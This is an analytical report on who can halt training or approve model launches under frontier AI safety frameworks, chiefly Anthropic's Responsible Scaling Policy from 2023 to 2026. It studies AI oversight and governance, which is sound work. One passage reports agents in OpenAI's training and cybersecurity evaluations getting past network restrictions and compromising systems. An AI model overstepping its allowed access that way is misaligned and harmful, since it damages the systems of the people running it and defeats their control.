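# Who can halt training or approve a launch under frontier AI safety frameworks

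## What safety frameworks are and how to read them for authority

A frontier safety framework is a document that sets out how an AI developer will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. These risks include help with building a biological weapon, large-scale cyberattacks, and an AI system escaping its developer's control. Each company writes and names its own framework. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework, and Meta's first was the Frontier AI Framework. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

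Most of the frameworks work in roughly the same way. The developer defines a capability threshold, meaning a level of dangerous ability that triggers extra safeguards, and tests its models against it. One threshold might be the ability to give a novice real help in making a known biological weapon. A model that reaches the threshold needs better protection against theft of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and against misuse by people with access to it. If those safeguards are not ready, the developer has to hold back the release, the training or both.

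The frameworks are often vague about who makes that call. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the same twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They found it unclear who held the final decision or a veto. The median score for risk governance was 20%, but a company that matched its best peer on every governance criterion would have scored 75%. Clearer rules are therefore possible, since most of them already appear in one developer's framework or another.

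### Where the idea came from

METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed the idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). A developer would declare in advance what level of AI capability it could handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions further deployment or scaling would be too dangerous. A good policy would cover limits (the test results that signal danger), protections, evaluation procedures, response and accountability. The power to stop falls under response, which concerns whether the developer is prepared to pause further capability improvements until its protections catch up.

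METR expected voluntary commitments to be inadequate and did not offer them as a substitute for regulation. It also allowed for a developer to continue openly if the developer judged the risk from its rivals' continued scaling to be unacceptably high. This was an early form of the competitor clauses in later frameworks. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023 and credited ARC Evals with inspiring it.

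The idea became an industry norm in May 2024, when sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Four more companies joined later. The full text, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits each signatory to publishing a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to assessing its models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training.

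Two of the paragraphs bear on authority. In paragraph IV, the companies promised explicit processes to follow if a model's risks reach thresholds they had set beforehand. They would continue developing and deploying the model only if they judged that the residual risk, the risk left after safeguards, would stay below those thresholds. "In the extreme", they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all", which covers training as well as release. But each company makes this judgment itself, against its own thresholds, and nobody outside the company has a vote.

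In Paragraph VI, the signatories agreed to maintain internal governance frameworks and to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" for carrying out their promises. They did not agree to create any particular office, require board approval or allow an outside veto. They also promised public transparency about all this, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit. Naming the person who can stop a training run seems unlikely to do either, but the exception leaves that judgement to the company too.

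Stelling and colleagues explain that safety frameworks now also fulfill legal disclosure duties. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish one, and signatories of the code of practice under the EU's AI Act must give one to the EU's AI Office.

### From pretraining to release

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text (and often images or other data) from an enormous collection. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts tasks, an automatic grader or a human scores the attempts, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. During training, engineers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at a given moment, and they can test these while the run continues.

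Internal deployment comes next, when the company uses the model on its own code, research or infrastructure. External deployment, the release to customers or the public, comes last, if it happens at all. The gap between the two can be long. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launch. Anthropic was using an early version of Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, six weeks before it announced the model.

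Definitions of internal deployment differ. Meta's definition, which appears in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), covers models "exclusively available to Meta personnel". Under that definition, a model stops counting as internally deployed once it is released, even if staff still use it for sensitive work. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) instead proposes that a model is internally deployed if it does privileged work inside the lab, such as AI research or maintaining core systems, whether or not the public also has access to it. The second definition is better for this report because a model with access to the company's own systems can do damage there regardless of who else uses it.

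Launch authority is the power to decide that a model may be released or put to use. Halt authority is the power to stop a training run or other development work already under way. A company can grant one without the other, though the two are easy to confuse.

A launch needs someone's approval, so it doesn't happen if the company never makes a decision, whereas a training run, once started, continues until it finishes or someone stops it. The person deciding on a launch also has a finished model and, ideally, a full set of test results, while the person considering whether to stop a run has only checkpoints and whatever the monitoring has picked up.

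Halting training and refusing a launch also guard against different harms. Refusing a launch keeps a dangerous model away from customers, but it doesn't stop thieves from taking the weights from the company's servers or a model from misbehaving during training. It would not have prevented the incidents described in *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026). Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations got past network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

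METR's 2023 proposal separated decisions about deployment from decisions about further development. In its example of a model that could help with bioweapons, a developer that could not prevent misuse would have to refrain from deploying the model, even internally. If the developer could not secure the weights, it would have to stop building more models with such capabilities. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, makes the same distinction in its framework, which calls for restricting deployment when deployment safeguards are weak and pausing development when security is weak.

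Of the twelve companies METR compared, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development, but only six had both. Amazon, Naver and xAI covered only deployment, and Magic and NVIDIA covered only development. METR counted somewhat generously. For Google DeepMind, it quotes the same passage under both headings, and that passage describes when a risk is acceptable, so the reader has to infer that work would otherwise stop.

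### Five questions to put to a framework

Rosenbacke and colleagues want every developer to state publicly who inside the organisation can stop the training or deployment of a frontier system. The power to recommend a stop, request a delay or publish concerns does not count. To examine a framework closely, a reader can break this demand into five questions, each of which needs asking separately about a launch and a training run in progress.

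1. Who recommends? This is the person or group that reviews the evidence and advises.
2. Who decides? This is the person or body whose yes or no takes effect.
3. Who can reverse the decision? Someone may be able to overrule a refusal, withdraw an approval or let halted work resume. The last of these powers is restart authority.
4. What triggers the decision? It may be a test result, a date, an incident or someone's request.
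5. What happens if nobody acts? Either the model stays put or the work goes on.

An advisory body can hold a good deal of power if it controls which issues reach the decision-makers. At Naver, a South Korean internet company, the board or its risk management committee makes the final decisions, but a working group determines which issues go to the board, so the board never decides on issues the group leaves out.

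The triggers for action matter as much as who has the authority to act, because the power to stop a training run is of little use if the evidence arrives after the run is over. Microsoft commits to running its first-stage tests during pretraining, after pretraining and again before deployment, so a bad result could in principle arrive in time to interrupt training. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, tied its main trigger to a coding benchmark score "at the end of a training run". That trigger can delay the next round of development but cannot interrupt the run that produced the score.

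The fifth question is the easiest for frameworks to leave open, and it may be the most important one for training. If a staff group has advised a halt and the executive who can order one has not replied, training continues unless the company has written a rule for that case, such as an automatic pause while the decision is pending.

### How wording carries authority

Small differences in wording affect how firmly a company is committed, and "will" versus "may" is the most familiar example. In the versions that METR collected, Microsoft wrote that it "will pause development and deployment" if it identifies a risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if continuing to run it would materially and unjustifiably raise the chance of a catastrophe. Only Microsoft's wording is a commitment to act. Stelling and colleagues found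 that most companies attach phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" to significant steps such as pausing development.

The verb can be misleading, though. "May" can grant real power when the sentence names the office that holds it. For example, under Anthropic's policy as it stood in 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, "may approve" interim safeguards. The strength of a "will" commitment depends on the condition attached to it. Microsoft's promise takes effect when Microsoft itself concludes that it cannot mitigate the risk, so much of the power lies with whoever gets to reach that conclusion.

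The grammatical subject of a commitment can also show who has authority. Microsoft's promise to pause has "we" as its subject, which doesn't identify who decides. Its launch policy is more specific, giving the final decision to the executive officers responsible for its AI governance programme, or their delegates. Cohere, a Canadian developer, is more specific still. Its chief executive delegates the final say on whether a product is ready to the chief scientist, so an outsider could ask that person afterwards why a product was released. G42 used the passive voice, writing that if security falls short, "further capabilities development of the model must be paused", which is a firm duty but doesn't name who must carry it out.

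Approval and notification are also easy to confuse, since both involve sending a document to senior people. Amazon's framework requires both. The team that runs the tests must report any model over a critical threshold to the senior vice president for model development, the chief security officer and legal counsel, but nothing has to wait for their reply. Separately, senior leadership must approve the safeguards before deployment. A rule that a board only "receives" or "reviews" a report gives its members information and perhaps influence, but not a veto.

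The last thing to check is when a review or objection happens relative to the decision. Amazon's leadership reviews the safeguard tests as part of its go/no-go decision, before the model is released. xAI writes that it may hold a post-mortem after an incident, which can improve the next decision but cannot change the one that led to the incident. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn of a subtler problem, in which a company logs a genuine objection only after the fact, so the record shows that somebody heard the dissent even though it could no longer change anything.

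### What silence in a public text can show

This evidence covers only published wording, which is an incomplete guide to what happens inside a company. If a framework has no rule about who may stop a training run, the company may still have one in an internal manual, a board resolution or its ordinary chain of command. A chief executive can presumably order almost any project to stop, even if the framework doesn't mention that power.

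Published frameworks are likely to have gaps. The EU code of practice lets companies publish a summary of their framework and remove details to protect security or commercially sensitive information, while the AI Office can see the unredacted text. Some companies also spread their rules over several documents. Anthropic, for example, has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its statutory obligations, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. METR similarly cautions in its own comparison that a gap between a published policy and a regulation does not necessarily mean that the company is violating the regulation.

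An omission still matters, because outsiders cannot hold a company to a rule they have never seen, and the company can change an unpublished rule without anyone noticing. It is sensible to separate what a company states, what its wording implies and what it leaves out. For example, G42 states that development must pause when security falls short, which implies that somebody at G42 can order the pause. The sentence does not specify who, and it would be a mistake to conclude either that nobody has the power or that the company's governance board, which oversees frontier models, must have it.

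The opposite error is to treat a clear rule as proof that the rule works in practice. A framework can name an officer with the power to stop a training run even if nobody has ever used that power. Rosenbacke and colleagues call a stop authority that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact", and they would rather a company plainly admit that it has not yet stopped anything than describe its process.

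## Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its newest model at the time, at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but are too unreliable to be much use to an attacker. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and run without human help.

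Anthropic drew up two lists of safeguards for each level. The containment measures, mostly protections against theft, had to be in place before Anthropic trained a model at that level or continued training it. The deployment measures had to be ready before anyone used the model, including Anthropic's own staff. As in METR's proposal, weak security could therefore stop a training run, while weak misuse protections could only stop a launch.

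### The original promise to pause

In version 1.0, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures for the relevant level. Scaling meant making AI systems more capable through more computing power or better algorithms. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, called this commitment perhaps the most notable aspect of the company's policy. The commitment remained in some form until Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026.

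A test result triggered the pause. Anthropic would test a model every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that counts better training methods as well as raw computing power), even in the middle of a run. It aimed to set the warning threshold low enough that a model would need about six times more effective compute to get from there to the dangerous level. If a model crossed the threshold just after one test, the next test would come after at most a fourfold increase, when the model would still need about 1.5 times more effective compute to reach the dangerous level. Because of this buffer, training could continue while staff ran the tests and waited for results.

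Anthropic set a numerical warning threshold for autonomy. A model reached it by passing half of the sample tasks, which included building a simple worm that spreads to badly secured computers. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries.

Under its 2023 policy, if a model triggered the alarm and the containment measures for the next level were ready, Anthropic would apply them and continue training. Otherwise it would "pause training" and assess how dangerous the model was. Anthropic wrote only that "we" would do this and did not name anyone to order the pause. It was more specific about the worst case, in which a model had already passed the next level during training. Staff would lock down access to the weights and immediately convene a group including the chief executive and the chief information security officer to decide whether to delete them.

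The restart rules were clearer. If the alarm turned out to be too sensitive, Anthropic had to write new tests and update the policy before training continued. If the model really was close to the next level, training could not resume until Anthropic had defined that level in the policy and implemented its containment measures. Policy updates needed approval from the board of directors, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), an outside body that helps choose the board's members. In effect, this gave the board a veto over restarting a paused run, although the policy did not give it the power to order a pause.

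### The Responsible Scaling Officer

In version 1.0, Anthropic also created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), a "designated member of staff" in charge of carrying out its commitments. The RSO would report to the board and the LTBT each quarter on progress, including any deficiencies, and would tell them sooner about substantial failures. Anthropic would also share its test results with both bodies. The RSO had no stated power to approve or refuse anything.

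Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 15 October 2024, added "approving relevant model training or deployment decisions" to the duties of the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). The RSO would base these approvals on assessments of the model's capabilities and safeguards. The RSO would also interpret the policy, review major contracts, check that the work had enough resources, handle reports of noncompliance and notify the board of serious cases. Anthropic did not define "relevant", so it is unclear whether the RSO had to approve the start of every large training run, the continuation of a run after a bad test, or something else.

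The RSO job went to senior executives who already had other roles. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) reported that Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, would succeed Sam McCandlish, the chief technology officer. Both were co-founders, and a co-founder can probably stop a project more easily than a mid-level compliance manager could. But both men also helped lead the company whose models they were supposed to hold back, so the RSO was not an independent check.

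### Two people with the final say

Version 2.0 of the policy replaced fixed warning triggers with a written argument. After a full round of testing, staff compiled a Capability Report arguing that the model was still safely below each capability threshold. The report went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who would "make the ultimate determination" on whether the argument was sufficient and decide "any deployment-related issues". If they found it insufficient, Anthropic would act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

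A model above the threshold needed a second document, the Safeguards Report, to make the case that the company's protections met the required standard. The same two people made the final decision. If they accepted the report, and further tests showed that the model did not need stronger protections, Anthropic could deploy models above the threshold and train more of them.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer therefore held launch authority jointly. The wording implies that each could block a launch by refusing to agree, but Anthropic did not state this or explain what would happen if they disagreed. Where the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic would follow "the Responsible Scaling Officer or CEO's judgment", which does not settle whose judgment applies if the two differ.

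If the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) decided to go ahead, they would share the decision, the report and any feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) "before moving forward". The directors and trustees could then object before a launch, but they had no vote, and Anthropic set no minimum time for them to read the material. Formally, the board had to approve only changes to the policy itself, which the chief executive and the RSO would propose. The board would consult the LTBT on those changes.

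On paper, the new test in version 2.0 was stricter in one respect, since Anthropic had to show that a model was safe enough, and failing to do so counted against the model. But the test also relied much more on judgment. The chief executive, who has an obvious commercial interest in launching models, was one of the two people who judged whether the argument for safety had succeeded. Under version 1.0, a model that passed half of the autonomy tasks had set off the alarm regardless of what the chief executive thought.

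Anthropic explained that predefined tests might miss new risks or be too conservative, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. In a review of its compliance during its first year under the policy, Anthropic disclosed that it had already replaced the sample autonomy tasks without updating the policy. One reading of an ambiguous passage required an update, and therefore the board's approval. In one risk area, Anthropic had also not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer meant to make it safe to keep training during testing. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

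### Stopping a run under version 2

The new pause clause was narrower than the old one. Once Anthropic had a model that required ASL-3 security, it would compare later models with that model during pretraining. If a later model matched or exceeded its capabilities before the security was ready, Anthropic would "pause training" until the security was in place and shown to be sufficient. The clause did not require a pause if only the protections against misuse were unfinished. A broader clause committed Anthropic to "restrict model deployment and further scaling" if it could not show that its safeguards met the required standard.

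As in 2023, the policy did not identify who would order a pause. But the chief executive and the RSO now decided whether the safeguards were adequate, so they could in effect let a paused training run resume after informing the board, without the policy update that version 1.0 had required.

A footnote in version 2.0 comes closest to giving one person the authority to halt training. If a model was "just barely below the threshold", the RSO "may choose to limit further training" to less than the usual fourfold increase until the ASL-3 measures were in place. The RSO could do this without the chief executive, and a low enough limit would end a run early. However, the power was optional and did not cover models that had crossed the threshold, where a halt would matter more. For those models, the policy referred to "we" rather than to a specific person.

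Under another footnote, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", which would leave it fewer reasons to pause. This applied if a rival passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and the situation posed a serious risk for the world. The rationale was that Anthropic's own model would then add little extra risk. In version 1.0, by contrast, Anthropic had refused to count other companies' models when judging its own risk, to avoid a race to the bottom. That version allowed a substantial loosening only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent.

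### The missing pause procedure

In version 1.0, Anthropic promised to document and test internal safety procedures, including one for pausing training after a warning sign, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In version 2.0, it committed to "develop internal safety procedures for incident scenarios" and listed "pausing training in response to reaching Capability Thresholds" first. The other scenarios were a security incident involving model weights, and severe jailbreaks (ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) or other vulnerabilities in deployed models. Anthropic also said it would run exercises to make sure it was ready.

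A procedure like this would normally specify who decides, who carries out the decision and what happens if the decision-maker is unavailable. Anthropic does not appear to have published one. Its page of policy updates, last revised on 26 May 2026, includes rules for reporting noncompliance but no procedure for pausing training and no mention of pause exercises. Anthropic promised only to develop the procedures, so leaving them unpublished isn't a breach, and it may well have developed them.

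The two updates in 2025 changed none of these clauses. Version 2.1, effective 31 March, added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes and split the threshold for automated AI research in two. Anthropic also dropped its commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. Instead, it promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

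Version 2.2 followed on 14 May. The changelog to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes one change, after which the ASL-3 security standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, meaning people who had, or could request, access to the systems that process model weights. Anthropic argued that the threats behind ASL-3 did not warrant that protection. The change made a training pause less likely, because the pause clause applied only while Anthropic fell short of this standard.

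### The ASL-3 decision of May 2025

Later that month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 standard, its first use of the higher level, and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. Anthropic had concluded only that it could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for helping people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

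In one trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the two models, participants with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average, while those who also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic had estimated beforehand that an improvement of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 times would add significant risk. Opus 4 was below the lower threshold, but Anthropic considered the result too close to rule out the need for ASL-3. Sonnet 4, at 1.7 times, stayed at ASL-2.

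Anthropic also said that its Frontier Red Team tested the models and wrote the capability report, which a separate Alignment Stress Testing team criticised. The report and the criticism went to the RSO and the chief executive, who "made the ultimate determination" on which standards the models required. Anthropic shared a capabilities report with the board and the LTBT, and listed both among the bodies overseeing the process. These roles match those set out in the policy.

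Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explained that after launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company's previous model, "we decided" to prepare the stronger protections for its next most advanced model whether or not they proved necessary. This decision may have mattered more than the later formal determination, because it meant the safeguards were ready and nobody had to choose between delaying the launch and breaking the policy. Anthropic did not identify who made the decision. The report also argued that the new safeguards met the ASL-3 standard but did not state who had accepted that argument, although the policy reserved this judgment for the chief executive and the RSO.

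Anthropic's account of the release decision omits the date of the determination, the content of the stress-testing team's criticism and any response from the board or the LTBT. It also does not say whether anyone considered pausing training. The question was relevant because Anthropic tested snapshots of both models throughout training and could have seen warning signs before the run ended. Read literally, the pause clause did not cover Opus 4, because it compared new models with an earlier model that required ASL-3 security, and no such model existed. Anthropic's general commitment not to train dangerous models without adequate safeguards still applied. The episode is therefore good evidence that the chief executive and the RSO used their launch authority, but it does not show who could have halted the run.

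When it announced the decision, Anthropic wrote that it might remove or adjust the ASL-3 protections if further testing showed that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold. It didn't specify who would decide this, but under the policy the same two people would, without needing the board's approval.

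## Anthropic's policy since February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. It replaced the entire previous policy and dropped the general commitment to pause training. Anthropic revised it four times within five months, and the latest version found for this report, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July.

Anthropic explained that the overall danger from AI depends on many developers. If one paused to improve its safeguards while the rest carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it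 does not promise to follow those recommendations if other developers do not.

Under version 2, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) decided about a model based on reports on its capabilities and safeguards. They now approve a Risk Report, which covers all of Anthropic's public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. In it, Anthropic describes the models' capabilities, their safeguards and the remaining risk, and explains why it believes the benefits justify that risk.

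The revisions after February mainly strengthened the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). In version 3.1, Anthropic stated explicitly that it could pause development whenever it saw fit, which it said was already true under version 3.0. Version 3.2 let the LTBT request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers, and it required Anthropic to brief the trust regularly. Version 3.3 did not change who decides. In version 3.4, Anthropic cut the number of employees who must receive Risk Reports in full.

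### How Anthropic approves a Risk Report

Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and draft the report. Other staff then comment on it, looking for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and claims that need more evidence. Anthropic will "usually" ask trusted outsiders for comments too. The report and the comments go to the chief executive and the RSO, who "make the ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any deployment or development plans that follow from it. After approving the report, they "promptly" share it with the board and the LTBT, along with their decisions and the staff comments.

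The specialists and the other staff have no vote, but the directors and trustees will see whether people inside the company thought the report too optimistic. Anthropic does not promise to pass on the outsiders' comments.

The board and the trust have less chance to intervene than before. Under version 2, the two executives had to share their decision "before moving forward". Now they only have to share it promptly after approving the report, so Anthropic could start acting on an approved plan before the other directors have seen the decision.

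### When the board and the trust must approve

The procedure changes if Anthropic's case depends heavily on what it calls marginal risk analysis, the argument that its own systems add relatively little risk given the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose. For example, a new model might be able to help a small group make a biological weapon, but a rival might already sell an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. Anthropic might then concede that the absolute risk is high and still argue that its own release would make little difference.

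If this kind of argument "plays a major role in a decision to move forward", both the board and the LTBT must explicitly approve the Risk Report, so either body can presumably block it by refusing. This is the only vote version 3.4 gives the directors or trustees on Anthropic's risk decisions.

Anthropic does not specify who judges whether marginal risk plays a "major" role, which would require the board's approval. The bar for disclosure is lower. If Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high and justifies going ahead "based partly" on marginal risk, the report must compare Anthropic with its competitors and describe what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. A report could therefore rely on marginal risk enough to require these passages but not enough to need the board's approval. The RSO makes the judgment calls when interpreting the policy, so the RSO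 may decide whether the executives' own approval is sufficient.

The exception also gives the two executives an incentive to conclude that the absolute risk is low, because they then need nobody else's approval. They make that judgment themselves, though staff and outside reviewers can dispute it.

The board and the trust approve a report, not a launch or a training run, and the report covers models that customers are already using. A refusal would presumably stop Anthropic from taking the new step that the report was meant to justify, but Anthropic does not specify whether it would also have to withdraw existing models or interrupt training.

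The board and the LTBT differ in how independent they are of management. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the LTBT generally elects and removes a majority of the directors, which Stokel-Walker's *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (2026) puts at four of the seven seats. But Dario Amodei, the chief executive, is a director, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, chairs the board. Version 3.4 does not require the chief executive to abstain when the board votes on a report he has already approved. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, so their separate approval is probably a stronger check than the board's.

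### Does the Responsible Scaling Officer have a veto?

The RSO's duties include "approving relevant model development or deployment decisions based on our risk assessments". In version 2.0, the phrase was "training or deployment decisions". "Development" seems broad enough to include training and other work on a model, but Anthropic still does not define "relevant".

The RSO can reasonably be read as having a veto, because a duty to approve something normally includes the power to refuse, and the chief executive and the RSO are supposed to make the final determination on a Risk Report together. The case is weaker for the board and the LTBT, which can block a report only under the marginal-risk exception. Mowshowitz overstated their power in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the February rewrite, where he saw "veto points" for the chief science officer, the chief executive,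 the board and the LTBT on big advances in capability.

Anthropic still does not state that a decision is invalid without the RSO's approval or explain what happens if the RSO and the chief executive disagree. If the chief executive opposes a launch, it almost certainly won't happen, even if the RSO approves it, because he runs the company. If the RSO opposes a launch that the chief executive wants, the outcome depends on whether the chief executive accepts the refusal. The chief executive could also argue that the decision was not a "relevant" one, although the RSO's authority to interpret the policy would weaken that argument.

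Anthropic does not specify who appoints the RSO or who can remove them. It describes the officer only as "a designated member of staff", which suggests that management chooses them. The policy sets no fixed term, does not require the board to agree to a dismissal and names no deputy. If the chief executive could replace the RSO during a dispute, the RSO's veto would be much weaker than if only the board or the LTBT could remove them.

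Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, wants investors to ask how Anthropic would resolve disagreements among management, the board and the trust. He recommends that AI companies specify who can impose a pause, what must change before work restarts and who can authorise an override. He also recommends that anyone who overrides a pause be required to record the reasons before the release. Version 3.4 contains no such rule for a disagreement between the RSO and the chief executive.

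Anthropic does not name the officer in version 3.4. Sam McCandlish held the post first, and Jared Kaplan succeeded him in October 2024. Anthropic's changelog lists no later handover, but it also omitted the 2024 one. If Kaplan still holds the post, he and the chief executive also share control of Anthropic as co-founders. All seven co-founders are initial members of the company that holds the founders' special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the LTBT does not choose.

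### Decisions between reports

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and does not tie publication to model releases. Each report describes the situation on a "coverage date", which can be up to 30 days before publication. A model released just after one coverage date might therefore not appear in a Risk Report for about seven months.

Anthropic must publish a separate analysis sooner in two situations. The first is when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose main risks it has already analysed in public. The second is when it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models it has already analysed. In the second case, Anthropic has 30 days from that determination to publish, and the model may already have been in use for some time before the determination. Anthropic's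 approval procedure for Risk Reports does not extend to these analyses.

Several important decisions can therefore fall between reports.

| Decision | Who decides under version 3.4 | What Anthropic must publish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Release a model to the public | The RSO approves it if it is a "relevant" decision | An analysis if the model is significantly more capable, then coverage in the next Risk Report |
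| Put a model to work inside the company | The same rule | An analysis within 30 days of finding significantly greater risk; the next Risk Report looks back at the decision |
| Start a training run | Presumably the same rule, as a "development" decision | Nothing specific to the run |
| Stop a run under way | Anthropic names nobody | Nothing specific |
| Resume a stopped run | Anthropic names nobody | Nothing specific |

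The chief executive and the RSO may have settled some of these questions in advance, since their approval of a Risk Report also covers "downstream" plans. For example, a plan they approved in February could cover a launch in April. But Anthropic does not specify how detailed these plans must be or whether new test results would cancel the approval. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, between the February and August reports.

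Anthropic also has a release process outside the policy. According to Sharma's account of the share filing, the company's Frontier Red Team analyses each model before release for capabilities that could help cyberattackers. Anthropic then decides case by case and may delay the model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use. A board committee on safety and risk helps oversee this work, but it is unclear from the filing who makes the final decision. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen any explicit requirement to defer to the board.

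When Anthropic deploys a model internally, it must discuss in its next Risk Report how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable in light of new information. This could improve later decisions, but a misaligned model can cause harm in the first weeks of internal use, well before the report appears.

### Trustees, reviewers and staff

Anthropic must brief the LTBT regularly on developments related to its Risk Reports, including model training, test results and safeguards. "Regularly" could mean every week or twice a year. The briefings could alert the trustees to a worrying training run while it was still going on, but the policy gives them no power to stop it. Their power over the board gives them leverage, but replacing directors to change a decision about one run would be slow and drastic.

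The trust can also order an external review of all or part of a Risk Report, which may be public or private. Anthropic chooses the reviewers after consulting the board, and the trust must approve the choice. Reviewers must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish their criticism if they leave out confidential information.

These reviews usually come too late to affect the original decision. Anthropic sends the report to the reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the LTBT, and asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. The comments may therefore appear more than five weeks after the chief executive and the RSO approved the report. Anthropic plans to work towards having the review finished before the board and the LTBT consider the report, and may later require this.

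The policy requires an external review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and omits so much that outside researchers could not judge the risk. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each declare that a report omits too much. Anthropic itself decides whether a model is highly capable. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress.

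"Doubling" means fitting two years of progress into one. If effective compute normally grew by a factor of 9 each year, the threshold would be growth by a factor of about 81 in one year. Anthropic clarified in version 3.4 that a steady pace would not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. AI could therefore do a very large share of the research without making external review compulsory.

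Anthropic's employees are another check. At least 200 of them must receive the final Risk Report with nothing removed, while the rest of the regular-clearance staff get a version with minimal redactions. Before version 3.4, all regular-clearance staff were supposed to get the full text. Anthropic said it made the change because some information was too sensitive to share so widely as the company grew. Any employee who receives the full report could still object if the public version left out something important.

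Staff who think the company has broken the policy can report it, anonymously or by name, to any of several recipients, including the RSO and at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, protect the person from retaliation and update the board every quarter on all reports, even those it could not substantiate. It must tell the board promptly about a substantiated breach that involves a material safety risk. Under an update that Anthropic released internally in February 2026 and published in March, employees can also ask informally whether something might violate the policy.

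If a complaint is about the RSO, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic has no equivalent rule for complaints about the chief executive, who is himself a board member. The reporting channel covers only breaches of the policy, and a decision can be dangerous without breaking any rule. An investigation does not automatically suspend the work being investigated, so a training run could finish before the board heard about the complaint.

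About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures. The reviewers could find, for instance, that Anthropic had skipped a required vote by the LTBT. They don't judge the quality of its decisions, such as whether the chief executive and the RSO should have approved a model.

### What the 2026 Risk Reports recorded

Anthropic published its first Risk Report under the new policy in February 2026. The last chapter includes an overall risk-benefit determination and a review of earlier development and deployment decisions. Both sections and the appendices start on page 91, so the two sections together take up at most a page. A first report had little to review, but a page is short for the company's overall judgment on whether the benefits justified the risks.

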